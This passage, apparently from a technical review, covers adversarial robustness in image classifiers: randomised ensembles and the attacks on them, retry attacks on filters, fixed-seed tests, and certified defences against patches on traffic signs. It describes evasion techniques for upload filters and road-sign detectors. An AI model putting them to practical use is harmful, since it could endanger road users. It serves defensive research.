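The smoothing certificate comes from the vote, and with enough noisy copies the vote is hardly random at all. A defence that answers from a single draw has no vote to rely on. Either its individual networks are robust, or it protects because the attacker doesn't know which of them will answer. The argument for this second kind of protection has three premises:

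1. The attacker has to choose a change before the system makes its draw.
2. The draw is secret, so the attacker knows only how likely each outcome is.
3. No single allowed change fools the model under every draw.

If all three conditions hold, some draws give the right answer whatever the attacker does. Timing and secrecy depend on how people use the system. Most of the research is about whether one change can fool every model, which depends on the models themselves.

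### A coin flip between two models

Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, give a small example in which the inputs are points on a line. Half the points are in class "minus" and lie at 0. The rest are in class "plus" and are split equally between −1 and +1. The attacker may move each point by at most 1. Model L labels points left of −½ "plus" and all others "minus", while model R labels points right of +½ "plus" and all others "minus".

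An attacker can make either model, used alone, misclassify every point. Against L, the attacker moves the minus points to −1 and the plus points at −1 to 0. L already misclassifies the plus points at +1. The same attack works against R with +1 and −1 swapped.

Suppose the system flips a coin between L and R for each input. A minus point that moves left fools only L, and one that moves right fools only R. No position within reach fools both, so the system classifies minus points correctly half the time. The coin doesn't help with plus points, because moving one to 0 fools both models. Overall accuracy under attack is therefore 25%, compared with 0% for each model alone.

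The attacker has a reason to be unpredictable too. If the minus points always moved right, the defender could always use L and reach 50%. If the attacker also flips a coin, neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone. Game theorists call this a *mixed Nash equilibrium*.

But a system that always answers "minus" reaches 50%, twice the accuracy of the coin flip. No classifier, random or not, can do better, because the attacker can move all the plus points to 0, where nothing distinguishes them from the minus points. The example shows that a coin flip can beat the two models it chooses between, but not that the best defence is random.

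### The theorems in favour of randomising

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (*Randomization matters*, 2020) proved a more general result for binary classification. In their game, the defender picks a classifier and the attacker then decides how to move each input. The attacker's score is the error rate minus a penalty $\lambda\,\Omega$, where $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1 and $\Omega$ is either the share of inputs moved or the average distance moved. The penalty represents the attacker's limited computation or wish to avoid detection.

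With this penalty, no pair of deterministic strategies is stable. Suppose the attacker is penalised for each input moved. The best attack then moves only the inputs that can cross the decision boundary, which leaves a strip beside the boundary empty of the class that belonged there. Any input now found in the strip probably comes from the other class, so the defender's best response is to relabel the strip. The old attack is no longer the best one against the new classifier, so the attacker changes it in turn. Without the penalty, a stable pair can exist. When two bell-shaped classes overlap, for example, the attacker can push every input towards the boundary without giving the defender a reason to move the boundary.

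Their second theorem shows how to improve on any deterministic classifier $h_1$. Find the best attack on $h_1$, and let $h_2$ be the best classifier against that attack. Then use $h_1$ with probability $\alpha$ and $h_2$ otherwise, where

$$\max(\lambda,\,1-\lambda)<\alpha<1.$$

The attacker's best score against this mixture is strictly lower than against $h_1$ alone.

But the improvement may be small. The attacker can keep using the old attack, which still works whenever the system draws $h_1$, so the score falls by at most $1-\alpha$, which is less than $\lambda$. With a penalty of $\lambda = 0.05 $ per input moved, the score falls by less than five percentage points. Standard robustness tests do not penalise changes within the limit, and the theorem guarantees no improvement in that case.

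Meunier and colleagues dropped the penalty and let both sides randomise. Write $\mu$ for the defender's distribution over classifiers, $Q$ for the distribution of inputs after the attack and $\ell$ for the loss. They proved that

$$\inf_\mu\max_Q\ \mathbb{E}[\ell]=\max_Q\inf_\mu\ \mathbb{E}[\ell].$$

When both play optimally, the defender's expected loss is the same whether the attacker responds to the defender's known odds or commits first and lets the defender respond. A defender who plays the best odds therefore loses nothing by publishing them, as long as the draws stay secret. Strategies arbitrarily close to an equilibrium always exist, and an exact equilibrium exists if the defender chooses from a finite pool of models. These results require only that the loss be bounded and that it take the higher value wherever it jumps, so an input exactly on the decision boundary counts as an error.

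The equation compares orders of play, not random and deterministic classifiers. A defender who can randomise can always do at least as well as one who can't, because they can still use the same model every time, but the two may tie. Meunier and colleagues note that an optimal deterministic classifier exists when the classes are far enough apart, but leave the general condition open.

### When a deterministic classifier does as well

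With two classes, some deterministic classifier always matches the random one. Let $h(x)$ be the probability that the random classifier outputs "plus" on input $x$. For any threshold $t$ between 0 and 1, define a deterministic classifier $g_t$ that outputs "plus" when $h(x)>t$.

For a minus input, let $H$ be the highest value of $h$ the attacker can reach from it. The random classifier is wrong with probability $H$, while $g_t$ is wrong exactly when $t<H$. If we choose $t$ uniformly between 0 and 1, $g_t$ is also wrong with probability $H$. The same reasoning works for plus inputs, using the lowest value of $h$ the attacker can reach. Averaged over all thresholds, the deterministic classifiers have the same error under attack as the random one, so at least one of them does no worse.

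In the coin-flip example, a threshold below ½ gives a classifier that answers "plus" on both sides and has 0% accuracy under attack. A threshold of ½ or more gives the classifier that always answers "minus", which has 50% accuracy under attack. The average is 25%, as expected.

*On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) describes which set of deterministic classifiers contains one at least as robust as the randomised classifier, both for random ensembles and for noise added to the input or the parameters. If the system draws from $M$ models with equal odds, that classifier can be found among voting rules of the form "answer plus if at least $k$ of the $M$ models do". Voting requires running every model, while a random draw requires running only one. With two classes, randomising may therefore save computation, but it can't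 make a system more robust than every deterministic classifier.

This fails with three classes. If one class sits at each corner of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 2, an attacker who can move an input by 1 can just reach the midpoint of either adjacent side. A deterministic classifier must give each midpoint one label. A class is safe only if both of its adjacent midpoints have its label, and then neither of the other classes is safe, so the best possible accuracy under attack is one third.

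Suppose two models classify every point except the midpoints by its nearest corner. Going round the triangle, one labels each midpoint with the corner before it, and the other with the corner after it. Each model alone mislabels one of the two midpoints next to every corner, so an attacker can always fool it and its accuracy is 0%. But exactly one of the two models is wrong at any midpoint the attacker chooses, so picking between them by coin flip gives 50% accuracy, which no deterministic classifier can match.

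*Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) uses graph theory to study problems with several classes and concludes that randomisation can be crucial for robustness. The triangle shows how this is possible, but not how often photographs of three or more kinds of object conflict in this circular way. How much a defender of real images could gain depends on that frequency.

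### Attacks on random ensembles

Pinot and colleagues also built a random ensemble with a method called *boosted adversarial training* (BAT). They adversarially trained one network, generated adversarial images against it, and trained a second network on those images. The system used the first network 80% of the time and the second 20%. On CIFAR-10, with $\ell_\infty$ changes of 8/255, it kept 55% accuracy under attack, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone. The attack used PGD on the average loss of the two networks, weighted by their exact odds, so the average had no sampling error.

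Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, showed that an attack using the exact average gradient can fail even when a successful change exists. Suppose two linear classifiers have boundaries at right angles, each at a distance of 0.8 from the input, and the attacker may make a change of $\ell_2$ length 1. A step straight towards either boundary crosses it and fools the ensemble half the time. The averaged gradient points diagonally between the two, and a step of length 1 in that direction moves the input only 0.71 towards each boundary, less than the 0.8 needed to cross either.

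Searching longer doesn't solve this problem, because a change with a higher average loss can fool fewer networks. When Dbouk and Shanbhag restarted the averaged attack ten times on a BAT ensemble, the ensemble still classified 62.95% of images correctly, slightly more than the 61.10% after a single run.

Their own attack, ARC, goes through the networks one at a time, starting with the one the system draws most often. For each network, it estimates the nearest decision boundary and adds a step that should cross it. It keeps the new change only if the ensemble's expected accuracy doesn't rise. The table gives robust accuracy for $\ell_\infty$ changes of 8/255, or 4/255 for ImageNet. SVHN is a set of photographed house numbers.

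| Dataset | One adversarially trained network, PGD | BAT, averaged attack | BAT, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 53.55% | 65.99% | 52.01% |
| CIFAR-10 | 45.66% | 61.10% | 40.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.29% | 33.37% | 17.45% |
| ImageNet | 24.33% | 35.92% | 19.54% |

The first and last columns come from different attacks, so they don't prove that the ensemble is worse than the single network. Dbouk and Shanbhag made a better comparison by varying the odds of choosing each network in a CIFAR-10 ensemble and using the ARC attack every time. Accuracy was highest when the system always used the first network.

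They also tested three networks that other researchers had trained to have different weaknesses. A random choice among the three was 43.36% accurate under the averaged attack but only 14.88% accurate under ARC, so the changes that ARC found fooled about 2.6 of the three networks on average. Yet each network withstood about 87% of the attacks made for the others. That resistance is therefore poor evidence for the premise that no single change fools them all.

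This matters for DRIFT, which trains its filters so that the gradients through them move closer to right angles with each other. Guesmi and Shafique's strongest attack on DRIFT averaged over the filters, so their 53.8% figure may be too high for the same reason.

### How much a random choice can gain

The condition under which a coin flip between two models helps is simple. Let $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ be the shares of inputs on which an attacker can fool each model. Let $P$ be the share on which the attacker can fool either model but no single change fools both. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that the error of the coin flip under attack is

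$$\tfrac12(\eta_1+\eta_2-P).$$

When a coin flip chooses between two models, an input counts fully towards the error rate under attack if one change fools both models. It counts half if fooling each model takes a different change, or if only one model can be fooled. Let $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ be the models' separate error rates under attack, and $P$ the share of inputs on which both can be fooled but only by different changes. The coin flip beats the better model exactly when $P>|\eta_1-\eta_2|$. Otherwise the defender should always use the better model. Uneven odds, such as 90 to 10, never beat the better of these two options.

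BAT does poorly on this test because its second network has almost no robustness of its own, so $\eta_2$ is close to 1. If the first network keeps 45.66% accuracy under attack, $P$ has to exceed 45.66% of all images. This means that for at least 84% of the images where the first network is vulnerable, there must be no change that fools both networks.

For $M$ models that are equally vulnerable, with error $\eta$, the theorem's extension gives a limit of $\eta/M$. Five networks with 42% robust accuracy each could thus reach 88% at best. Dbouk and Shanbhag tried to get closer with a method called BARRE, which trains each new network on attacks against the whole ensemble, including the new network itself. They tested it with ARC on CIFAR-10, with $\ell_\infty$ changes of 8/255:

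| Network type | One network | Random choice, networks trained separately | Random choice, BARRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, five networks | 41.99% | 45.77% | 47.35% |
| MobileNetV1, five networks | 46.22% | 49.57% | 49.91% |
| ResNet-18, four networks | 48.72% | 51.43% | 52.13% |

The gain is between three and six points, and most of it comes from training several networks from different starting weights. It persisted under an attack designed for random ensembles, but it is far below the theoretical limit. On most images where the networks are vulnerable, the same change evidently fools nearly all of them.

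Averaging the outputs of several networks protects about as well as choosing one network at random. With four ResNet-20 networks, a deterministic ensemble kept 46.34% accuracy under attack, and a random choice among four BARRE networks kept 46.44%. The random choice needed a quarter of the computation, which seems the best argument for it, at least where the attacker gets only one attempt.

These figures may still fall. *Adversarial attacks for mixtures of classifiers* (Gnecco-Heredia et al., 2023) argues that existing attacks on random ensembles lack properties a good attack should have, and proposes a new attack with guarantees for binary linear classifiers.

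### An attacker who can try again

Some attackers need only one success and lose nothing by failing. Someone trying to get a forbidden picture past an upload filter, for example, can resubmit it until it gets through. If the filter makes a fresh draw each time and is right with probability $p$, it blocks all $N$ attempts with probability $p^N$. The coin flip that was right half the time would block five attempts in a row only about 3% of the time.

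Lucas and colleagues compare this with a system that makes its draw once and keeps it, so the attacker gains nothing by repeating an attempt. They state that the random version can never do better than the fixed one, which is true on average over the possible fixed draws but can be false for a particular image. If $p$ is 0.9, one fixed draw in ten gets the image wrong on the first attempt and every later one.

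Raising an average accuracy to the power $N$ would also be a mistake, because the accuracy lost over repeated attempts depends on how many images the classifier gets right only some of the time. Suppose a random classifier is right 90% of the time overall. If it is always right on 90% of the images and always wrong on the rest, its accuracy after ten attempts is still 90%. If it is right with probability 0.9 on every image, its accuracy after ten attempts is 35%.

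A vote moves images towards the extremes. Take an image on which the base classifier is right for 60% of noisy copies and gives one other label for the rest. The table gives the chance that the system is right once and 20 times in a row:

| Noisy copies per answer | One attempt | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.004% |
| 100 | 97% | about 58% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

Lucas and colleagues found the same pattern on CIFAR-10. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each test image and grouped the results into votes of different sizes. Even with the usual 100 copies per vote, accuracy fell as the number of attempts grew, although the attacker resubmitted the images unchanged.

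Fixing the draw only stops an attacker from retrying the same picture. An attacker who doesn't care which picture gets through can submit different ones. At 90% accuracy per picture, the classifier has a 12% chance of getting 20 unrelated pictures all right, whether or not the draw is fixed.

*PopSkipJump* (2021), which develops an attack on random classifiers that needs only their labels, points out that repeated queries also reveal the probability of each label at any input to any desired precision. With 100 queries, the standard error is at most five percentage points. The attacker can use these probabilities to search for a better change to the input without knowing the individual draws.

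### What happens when the seed is fixed

If unpredictability were the source of protection, fixing a defence's random numbers should make it much weaker. Lucas and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by resetting the *seed*, the starting value of the random number generator, before every prediction. They attacked both the fixed and the random versions with PGD.

For randomised smoothing, fixed and fresh noise gave the same robust accuracy with about five or more noisy copies. An attacker who knew the noise patterns did no better than one who didn't. This is good evidence that the vote over the copies provides the protection. The certificate doesn't carry over to fixed noise, though, because it assumes the noise is independent of the attacker's change.

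Theory suggests that a vote over fixed draws can be safe even when the attacker knows them all, but the guarantee requires many more than five draws. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) proves that a majority vote over $t$ fixed draws comes close to the performance of the random classifier once $t$ is of the order of $\log|\mathcal{A}|$, where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of options open to the attacker. Suppose that under every allowed change, at least 70% of draws classify an image correctly. By a standard probability bound, the chance that a vote over $t$ draws is wrong for a given change is at most $e^{-0.08t}$. A small colour image has $17^{3072}$ possible changes of up to 8 brightness levels per value, and about 109,000 draws are enough to make it 99.9% certain that the vote is right for all of them. This bound is cautious, but five draws is so far below it that a better search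 than PGD might well succeed against five known noise patterns.

Lucas and colleagues also tested an *energy-based* defence, in which one network both classifies images and scores how natural they look. The defence adds noise to the input, then nudges the image towards a higher score. Fixed and fresh noise gave nearly identical results, even with only one noisy copy of the input.

DiffPure behaved differently. The original random version kept 88% accuracy under attack, compared with 67% for a version with one fixed seed and 83% for one that used two seeds in turn. A version with three seeds matched the original. Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of the protection comes from the denoising rather than the randomness.

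These figures provide little evidence because the attack was too weak. DiffPure classifies about 90% of ordinary images correctly, so an attack that leaves its accuracy at 88% has had almost no effect. Lee and Kim reduced its accuracy to 46.84% by using a better gradient in their attack.

The attack also missed changes that would have fooled the model when there were only two or three seeds, as the limit for random ensembles shows. If we treat each seed as a separate model with an error of 33% under attack, a random choice between two can't have an error below 16.5%, and a choice among three can't go below 11%. The measured errors were 17% and 12%. DiffPure could get this close to the limits only if there were almost no images on which one change fools two seeds. Yet it misclassifies about a tenth of images without any attack, and presumably gets many of these wrong with every seed.

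Lucas and colleagues may also not have removed all the randomness from their "deterministic" version of DiffPure. They describe the noise added at the start as the only random part, but the denoising process draws more noise at every step, and it is unclear whether the reset fixed those later draws too.

In the stronger test by Liu and Wei, by contrast, their purifier lost more than half of its robust accuracy once the attacker knew the draws. Secrecy may therefore account for much of the protection that diffusion purifiers give, unless a better search would let an attacker who doesn't know the draws do as much damage.

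A fixed seed is a secret that can leak. If every copy of a product uses the same seed, someone who extracts it from one copy can run PGD against the exact classifier and check that the attack works before using it anywhere. Fresh draws leave no single value to steal, but an attacker who can predict the generator's output can do the same thing.

On the other hand, a fixed seed makes a defence easier to test. Lucas and colleagues propose checking PGD against a brute-force search of a few randomly chosen directions around an image. On the deterministic defence with a discontinuous activation function, one run of PGD found 63% of the images known to be vulnerable, while the brute-force search found 95%. On an undefended network the figures were 92% and 98%. The larger gap showed that the defence was hiding harmful changes from the gradient. This comparison is much harder when the classifier's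 answers change from one query to the next.

### One attempt or many, a secret draw or a known one

Much of the disagreement depends on $p$, the share of the time the system is right under the attacker's best change. The table compares an image with $p=40\%$ and one with $p=70\%$, assuming two classes.

| Situation | Chance of only right answers, $p=40\%$ | Chance of only right answers, $p=70\%$ |
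|---|---|---|
| One secret draw, one attempt | 40% | 70% |
| One secret draw per attempt, 20 attempts | almost 0% | 0.08% |
| One draw that the attacker knows | 0% to 40% | 0% to 70% |
| Vote over very many draws | 0% | 100% |

Pinot and colleagues are right about images like the one that 40% of draws classify correctly, where the attacker can make most draws fail but not all. A vote would misclassify every such image, while a single secret draw classifies some of them correctly, as long as the attacker gets only one attempt. Lucas and colleagues are right about images like the one that 70% of draws classify correctly, because a vote makes the right answer reliable and the attacker no longer gains by repeating the attack. If a defence faces many images of both kinds, it loses some protection whether it uses a vote or a single draw.

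The number of attempts an attacker makes depends on the consequences of failure. If a service blocks an account after the first attack it recognises, a 40% chance of recognition may deter someone who has only one account. A person who puts a sticker on a road sign loses nothing when the first car reads the sign correctly, and each later car or video frame gives the attack a new random draw.

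## Guarantees against patches from votes over parts of the image

A sticker usually changes an image too much for a Gaussian smoothing certificate to cover. Suppose a 5×5 patch on a 32×32 colour image changes each of its 75 values by 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. The change has an $\ell_2$ length of about 4.3, which exceeds the certificate's limit of 3.8 for 100,000 votes at $\sigma=1$. For a 32×32 patch on a 224×224 photograph, the same change per value gives a length of about 28.

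A better defence, *ablation*, relies on the attacker being unable to change pixels outside the patch. It classifies many views of the image, each with all but a small part blanked out, and returns the most frequent label. A view that contains none of the patch is identical to the same view of the clean image, so the attacker can't change its vote.

### From random pixels to every band

An earlier form of ablation, which kept a few pixels chosen at random, was meant for attackers who may change a limited number of pixels anywhere. It works poorly against patches. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, show why with a 3×3 patch on an 8×8 image. Four pixels chosen at random include part of the patch 46% of the time, but a 2×2 block overlaps it only 25% of the time. An image is also easier to recognise from connected pixels than from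 scattered ones.

Connected views are also few in number. The random method worked best on handwritten digits when it kept 45 of 784 pixels, and there are about $4\times10^{73}$ ways to choose them. That is too many to try, so the defender has to draw a sample and allow for sampling error. But a 32×32 image has only 32 vertical bands of a given width, if a band that runs off one edge continues at the other. Levine and Feizi therefore classify every band, a method called *derandomised smoothing*. The vote counts are exact, so the certificate holds with certainty instead of 99.9% confidence.

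Removing the randomness improved the defence. On CIFAR-10 with 5×5 patches, a vote over randomly drawn bands certified 50.4% of validation images, while a vote over all bands certified 57.4%. Part of the gain comes from avoiding sampling error, and the rest from a looser requirement. With sampling, a label must be shown to have more than half the votes, but with exact counts a large enough lead is sufficient. The attacker may know everything about this defence, because all its protection comes from the vote and there is no random draw to keep secret.

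### How large a lead is safe

A band of width $s$ that starts at column $j$ covers columns $j$ to $j+s-1$. If an $m\times m$ patch occupies columns $i$ to $i+m-1$, the two overlap exactly when

$$i-s+1\ \le\ j\ \le\ i+m-1,$$

which is true for $m+s-1$ starting positions. In the worst case, all of these bands voted for the leading label $A$ before the attack and vote for the runner-up after it. Each one costs $A$ a vote and gives its rival one, so the lead shrinks by two. The answer is therefore safe if, for every other label $c$,

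$$n_A-n_c>2(m+s-1),$$

where $n_A$ and $n_c$ are the vote counts on the image before the attack.

With 32 columns, $m=5$ and $s=4$, the patch touches 8 bands, and $A$ needs a lead of more than 16. A vote of 25 to 7 is safe, because the worst attack leaves it at 17 to 15. A vote of 24 to 8 could end in a tie. 20 votes for $A$ are enough if no other label has more than three.

This rule is more cautious than necessary because it counts votes the runner-up already has among those the attacker can flip. *Efficient Certified Defenses against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers* (Metzen and Yatsura, 2021) instead checks each position of the patch, gives all the touched votes to the rival and counts the untouched ones as they are. Suppose $A$ leads by 23 to 9 and the nine votes are spread evenly around the image. Any eight neighbouring bands then include at least two of the nine, so the attacker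 can take at most six votes from $A$. The worst result is again a 17 to 15 win for $A$, although its original lead of 14 fails the simpler rule. The change typically raises the certified accuracy of the same network by about three percentage points.

### Accuracy and speed

On CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi certified 57.6% of test images against 5×5 patches, with 83.8% accuracy without attack. The best earlier method, which traced the possible effects of a patch through the network's layers, certified 30.3%, with 47.8% accuracy without attack. On ImageNet, Levine and Feizi certified only 13.9% of images against 42×42-pixel patches, about 2% of the picture, with 44.6% accuracy without attack.

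Salman, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers*, kept the vote and replaced the network. A *vision transformer* cuts the picture into small squares, called tokens, and relates all of them to one another in every layer. The defender can simply leave out the tokens that are completely blank. A convolutional network such as ResNet-50 has to process the blank area too, and combines distant parts of the picture only after several layers. The table gives their ImageNet results for bands 19 columns wide:

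| Base classifier | Accuracy without attack | Certified, 1% patch | Certified, 2% patch | Certified, 3% patch | Seconds per 1,024 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 51.5% | 22.8% | 18.3% | 15.3% | 149.5 |
| ViT-S | 63.5% | 36.8% | 31.6% | 27.9% | 14.0 |
| ViT-B | 69.3% | 43.8% | 38.3% | 34.3% | 31.5 |
| ViT-B, every tenth band | 68.3% | 36.9% | 36.9% | 31.4% | 3.2 |

ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-S are about the same size, so the 13-point difference for 2% patches is good evidence that transformers classify mostly blank images better. Using only every tenth band makes ViT-B ten times faster, so it takes only about five times as long as a single pass through an ordinary ResNet-50. The certified accuracy in that row is the same for 1% and 2% patches, probably because both sizes can touch the same number of the remaining bands.

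On CIFAR-10, the smoothed ViT-B had 90.8% accuracy without attack and 67.6% certified accuracy. Salman and colleagues give the patch size as 4×4, but *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) lists the older results from the same column of their table under patches covering 2.4% of the image, which would be 5×5.

In Metzen and Yatsura's network, each output depends only on a small window of the image, so one pass yields all the votes. The network certified 60% of CIFAR-10 images against 5×5 patches and had 86% accuracy when not attacked. Processing all 10,000 test images took 43 seconds.

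### Hiding the patch instead

The vote costs accuracy because each view shows so little of the picture. A *masking* defence does the opposite and blanks out only enough to hide the patch. *PatchCleanser* (2021) introduced the best-known version, which works with any classifier and always gives an answer. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, set out its procedure:

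1. Choose a set of masks such that at least one of them covers the patch completely, wherever it is.
2. Classify the image under each mask in turn. If all the answers agree, return that label.
3. Otherwise, take each mask whose answer differs from the majority and add every other mask to it as a second one. If its answer never changes, return that answer.
4. If no such mask exists, return the majority label.

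The certificate requires the classifier to label the clean image correctly under every mask and every pair of masks. Let $M$ be the mask that covers the patch. With $M$ in place, the attacked and clean images are identical, so the answer is right and stays right under any second mask. If all the answers in step 2 agree, they agree on the right label. If the majority is wrong, step 3 can return the answer under $M$. It can't return a wrong answer from another mask, because adding $M$ as the second mask corrects that answer. If the majority is right, step 3 rejects every dissenting answer and the defence returns the majority label.

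Masking has the best established results. Chattopadhyay and colleagues list PatchCleanser at 83.9% accuracy without attack on ImageNet and 62.1% certified accuracy for 2% patches. Lyu and colleagues cite 82.4% and 64.9% for a version with better training. In *MRCert* (2026), Zhou, Wei and colleagues compare defences using the same underlying network and 32×32 patches. The masking defence *PatchCURE* (2023) reached 81.4% accuracy without attack and 53.4% certified accuracy, while a recent voting defence reached 71.4% and 41.2%. PatchCURE's lower certified accuracy compared with PatchCleanser may reflect its design, which deliberately trades robustness and accuracy against computation.

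Lyu and colleagues claim much higher figures for CertMask, with 75.5% certified on ImageNet for 2% patches and 96.4% on CIFAR-10 for 2.4% patches. CertMask uses a single round of masks. They prove that at least $k$ masks cover any patch, but not that the final rule picks the right label. The rule returns a label with exactly $k$ votes if there is one, and otherwise the majority label. Suppose $k=6$, and the six masks that cover the patch give the right label. If one other mask also gives the right label and all the rest give the same wrong one, the right label has seven votes, no label has six, and the rule returns the wrong label because it has the majority. Until someone closes this gap, the figures shouldn't count as certified accuracy in the usual sense.

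One round of masks is enough for *certified detection*, a weaker guarantee that an attack will be detected, but not that the correct answer, such as what a road sign says, will be recovered. If the classifier gives the right answer on the clean image under every mask, a patch that changes the unmasked answer will make it differ from the answer under the mask that covers the patch, and the system can raise an alarm. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) reports a detection method that certifies almost every image it classifies correctly.

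### When the mask hides the sign

Masks can hide the object along with the patch. Saxena and colleagues tested PatchCleanser on German traffic signs against square patches covering 2.4% of the picture. They used 36 masks, so certifying an image required 666 correct classifications, one for each mask and one for each of the 630 pairs of masks. With the defence and no attack, a normally trained ResNet-50 was 96.1% accurate, but only 4.8% of the images could be certified. Many signs differ only in a small symbol at the centre, which a single mask can cover. In tests with a smaller network, none of the 651 speed-limit signs was certified.

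They then trained the ResNet-50 on images hidden by random pairs of the same masks, with extra weight on the centre. Certified accuracy rose to 60.0%, while accuracy without attack fell to 93.7%. The proof still holds because it does not depend on how the network was trained. They report no separate figure for speed-limit signs after this training, and it is hard to see how the network could tell a 30 from an 80 once the masks hide the digits.

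Masking also has trouble certifying an image that already contains a patch. A band vote can certify such an image, by the same symmetry as Gaussian smoothing. The usual masking certificate requires the classifier to give the same answer on every masked view, but the answer changes when a mask hides the patch. Zhou and colleagues prove that this certificate fails on every successfully attacked version of a certified image. Their method, which uses up to four masks at once, certified 24.8% of attacked ImageNet images with 32×32 patches, while PatchCURE certified none. On clean images, however, its certified accuracy was 39.5%, 14 points below PatchCURE's.

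### Why resolution matters little

Guarantees from independent noise on every pixel value weaken as the number of values grows. The band vote mostly escapes this, because the share of votes within the attacker's reach is

$$\frac{m+s-1}{w}$$

for an image $w$ columns wide. If the same scene is photographed at $r$ times the resolution, the patch, the bands and the image all become $r$ times wider, and the share becomes

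$$\frac{m+s}{w}-\frac{1}{rw}.$$

The share is 25% in the example with 32 columns and 27.7% with 224 columns, a patch of 35 and bands of 28. It can never exceed 28.1%. From 32 to 224 columns, the $\ell_2$ length of the same sticker grows sevenfold, from 4.3 to about 30.

The formula doesn't guarantee that the network's votes will be correct, and certified accuracy is much lower on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. The difficulty of the task seems to explain this better than image resolution does. Zhou and colleagues tested the same voting method on two datasets, using 224×224 images and 32×32 patches for both. Certified accuracy was 87.6% on Imagenette, which has ten classes, and 41.2% on ImageNet, which has a thousand.

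Computation grows with resolution. Classifying every vertical band takes 32 passes for a 32×32 image and 224 for a 224×224 one. Levine and Feizi also tried square blocks, which would need 1,024 and 50,176 passes for the same image sizes. Skipping some bands reduces the computation, as does using a fixed number of masks whose size grows with the image. Zhou and colleagues certified the whole ImageNet validation set in 34 hours on one graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds per image.

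### Larger, longer and more numerous patches

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches*, object that certificates require the defender to know the patch size. This is a serious problem for masks, since a mask that is too small never hides the whole patch. It matters less for bands, because the vote doesn't use $m$. The defender can count the votes first and then use the lead to work out the largest patch that could not change the result. With 32 bands of width 4, a unanimous vote guarantees the prediction against any patch up to 12 columns wide.

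Yang and colleagues propose estimating the patch's size by shrinking the masks until the answers stop being consistent. They assume that any visible pixel of the patch is enough to fool the classifier. An attacker has no reason to make a patch like that, so the estimate can't support a guarantee.

The certificate depends on a patch's shape as well as its area. A strip of tape four pixels high across a 224×224 image covers less than 2% of it but touches every vertical band, so the certificate fails. Horizontal bands would handle this strip but fail against a vertical one.

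Several patches are harder to defend against than one. In the example, two 5×5 patches far enough apart touch 16 of the 32 bands, so $A$ would need a lead of more than 32 votes, which is impossible with only 32 bands voting. The stickers on the stop sign were separate patches like these, and a single square large enough to enclose them all would take up much of the sign. Masking needs more masks at once to cover a second patch, and each extra mask hides more of the image. Zhou and colleagues report that neither PatchCURE nor the voting defence could certify any 224×224 image against two patches of 48×48 pixels or more.

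Even one patch leaves too little to recognise if it is large enough. PatchCleanser's certified accuracy on ImageNet fell to 20.5% for a patch covering a quarter of the image, according to Yang and colleagues, who note that some objects in these datasets are smaller than that. Neither approach offers any guarantee against a poster over the whole sign, light projected across it or a film on the camera lens, because these attacks affect every view of the sign. A small sticker could also break the assumption that the other pixels stay the same, for example if it is bright enough to change the camera's exposure. Saxena and colleagues used only digital patches, so their tests don't measure how often that would happen on a road.

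## Randomised detectors tested against printed patches

An attacker who sticks a printed patch on a road sign must choose the pattern before any car arrives. A random defence has to make its draw after the attacker has chosen, and a car that makes a fresh random draw for every camera frame always does. This changes little when the attacker projects light instead. In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025), Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues shine a pattern onto signs with an infrared torch that takes tens of seconds to set up, while a car's camera records several frames a second.

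A patch has to work at distances, at angles and in light that the attacker can't predict, so attackers already optimise it with expectation over transformation (EOT). Zimmer and colleagues average over changes in brightness, misaligned projection and shifts of the image. An attacker who knows the defence can include its random draws in the same average. Noise that would mask a faint pattern may also leave a bold patch intact. The defence therefore depends on whether one printable pattern can hide a sign from the detector on most draws.

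### Changing the model over time

A *moving target defence* keeps replacing part of a system so that what an attacker has learnt about it goes out of date. In *Moving Target Defense for Embedded Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples* (2019), Song, Yan and Tan applied the idea to cameras. They assume that the attacker has the factory model, so the system generates several new models after deployment and uses them together to detect and correct attacks. The design relies on attacks made for one model rarely fooling another. Running the models one after another and stopping early cuts the computation time by up to a factor of five.

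This helps against an attacker who has only the factory model, because their gradients come from the wrong network. It helps less against a white-box attacker, who knows how the system generates its models and can generate similar ones and optimise a patch against them. Replacing the models more often makes a stolen copy useless sooner, but it doesn't change the distribution the models are drawn from.

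*Sardino* (2022), from the same group, generates its models with a *hypernetwork*, a network that turns random numbers into the weights of another network. It protects a traffic-sign classifier by taking a majority vote over the generated models. It resisted attacks better than a similar generator trained only to make the weights differ. The proposed explanation is that the other generator never saw attacked images in training.

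In 2025, Xu, Guo and colleagues extended the approach to LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) explain in *AdROD* that camera detectors are harder to protect because LiDAR attacks typically add a few false points and leave the vehicle's shape largely intact, while a patch on a sign corrupts the features a camera detector needs.

### Ten new detectors for each frame

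AdROD is meant to stop patches from hiding objects from a car's camera. It starts from YOLO-small, a fast detector trained on COCO, a large set of everyday photographs. Its always-on form draws ten random vectors for every frame and uses each to make a modified detector.

Part of the change is a small update to the weights. If a layer has the weight matrix $\Theta$ with $b$ rows and $a$ columns, the hypernetwork generates two thin matrices, $B$ with $r$ columns and $A$ with $r$ rows, and the new weights are

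$$\Theta' = \Theta + BA.$$

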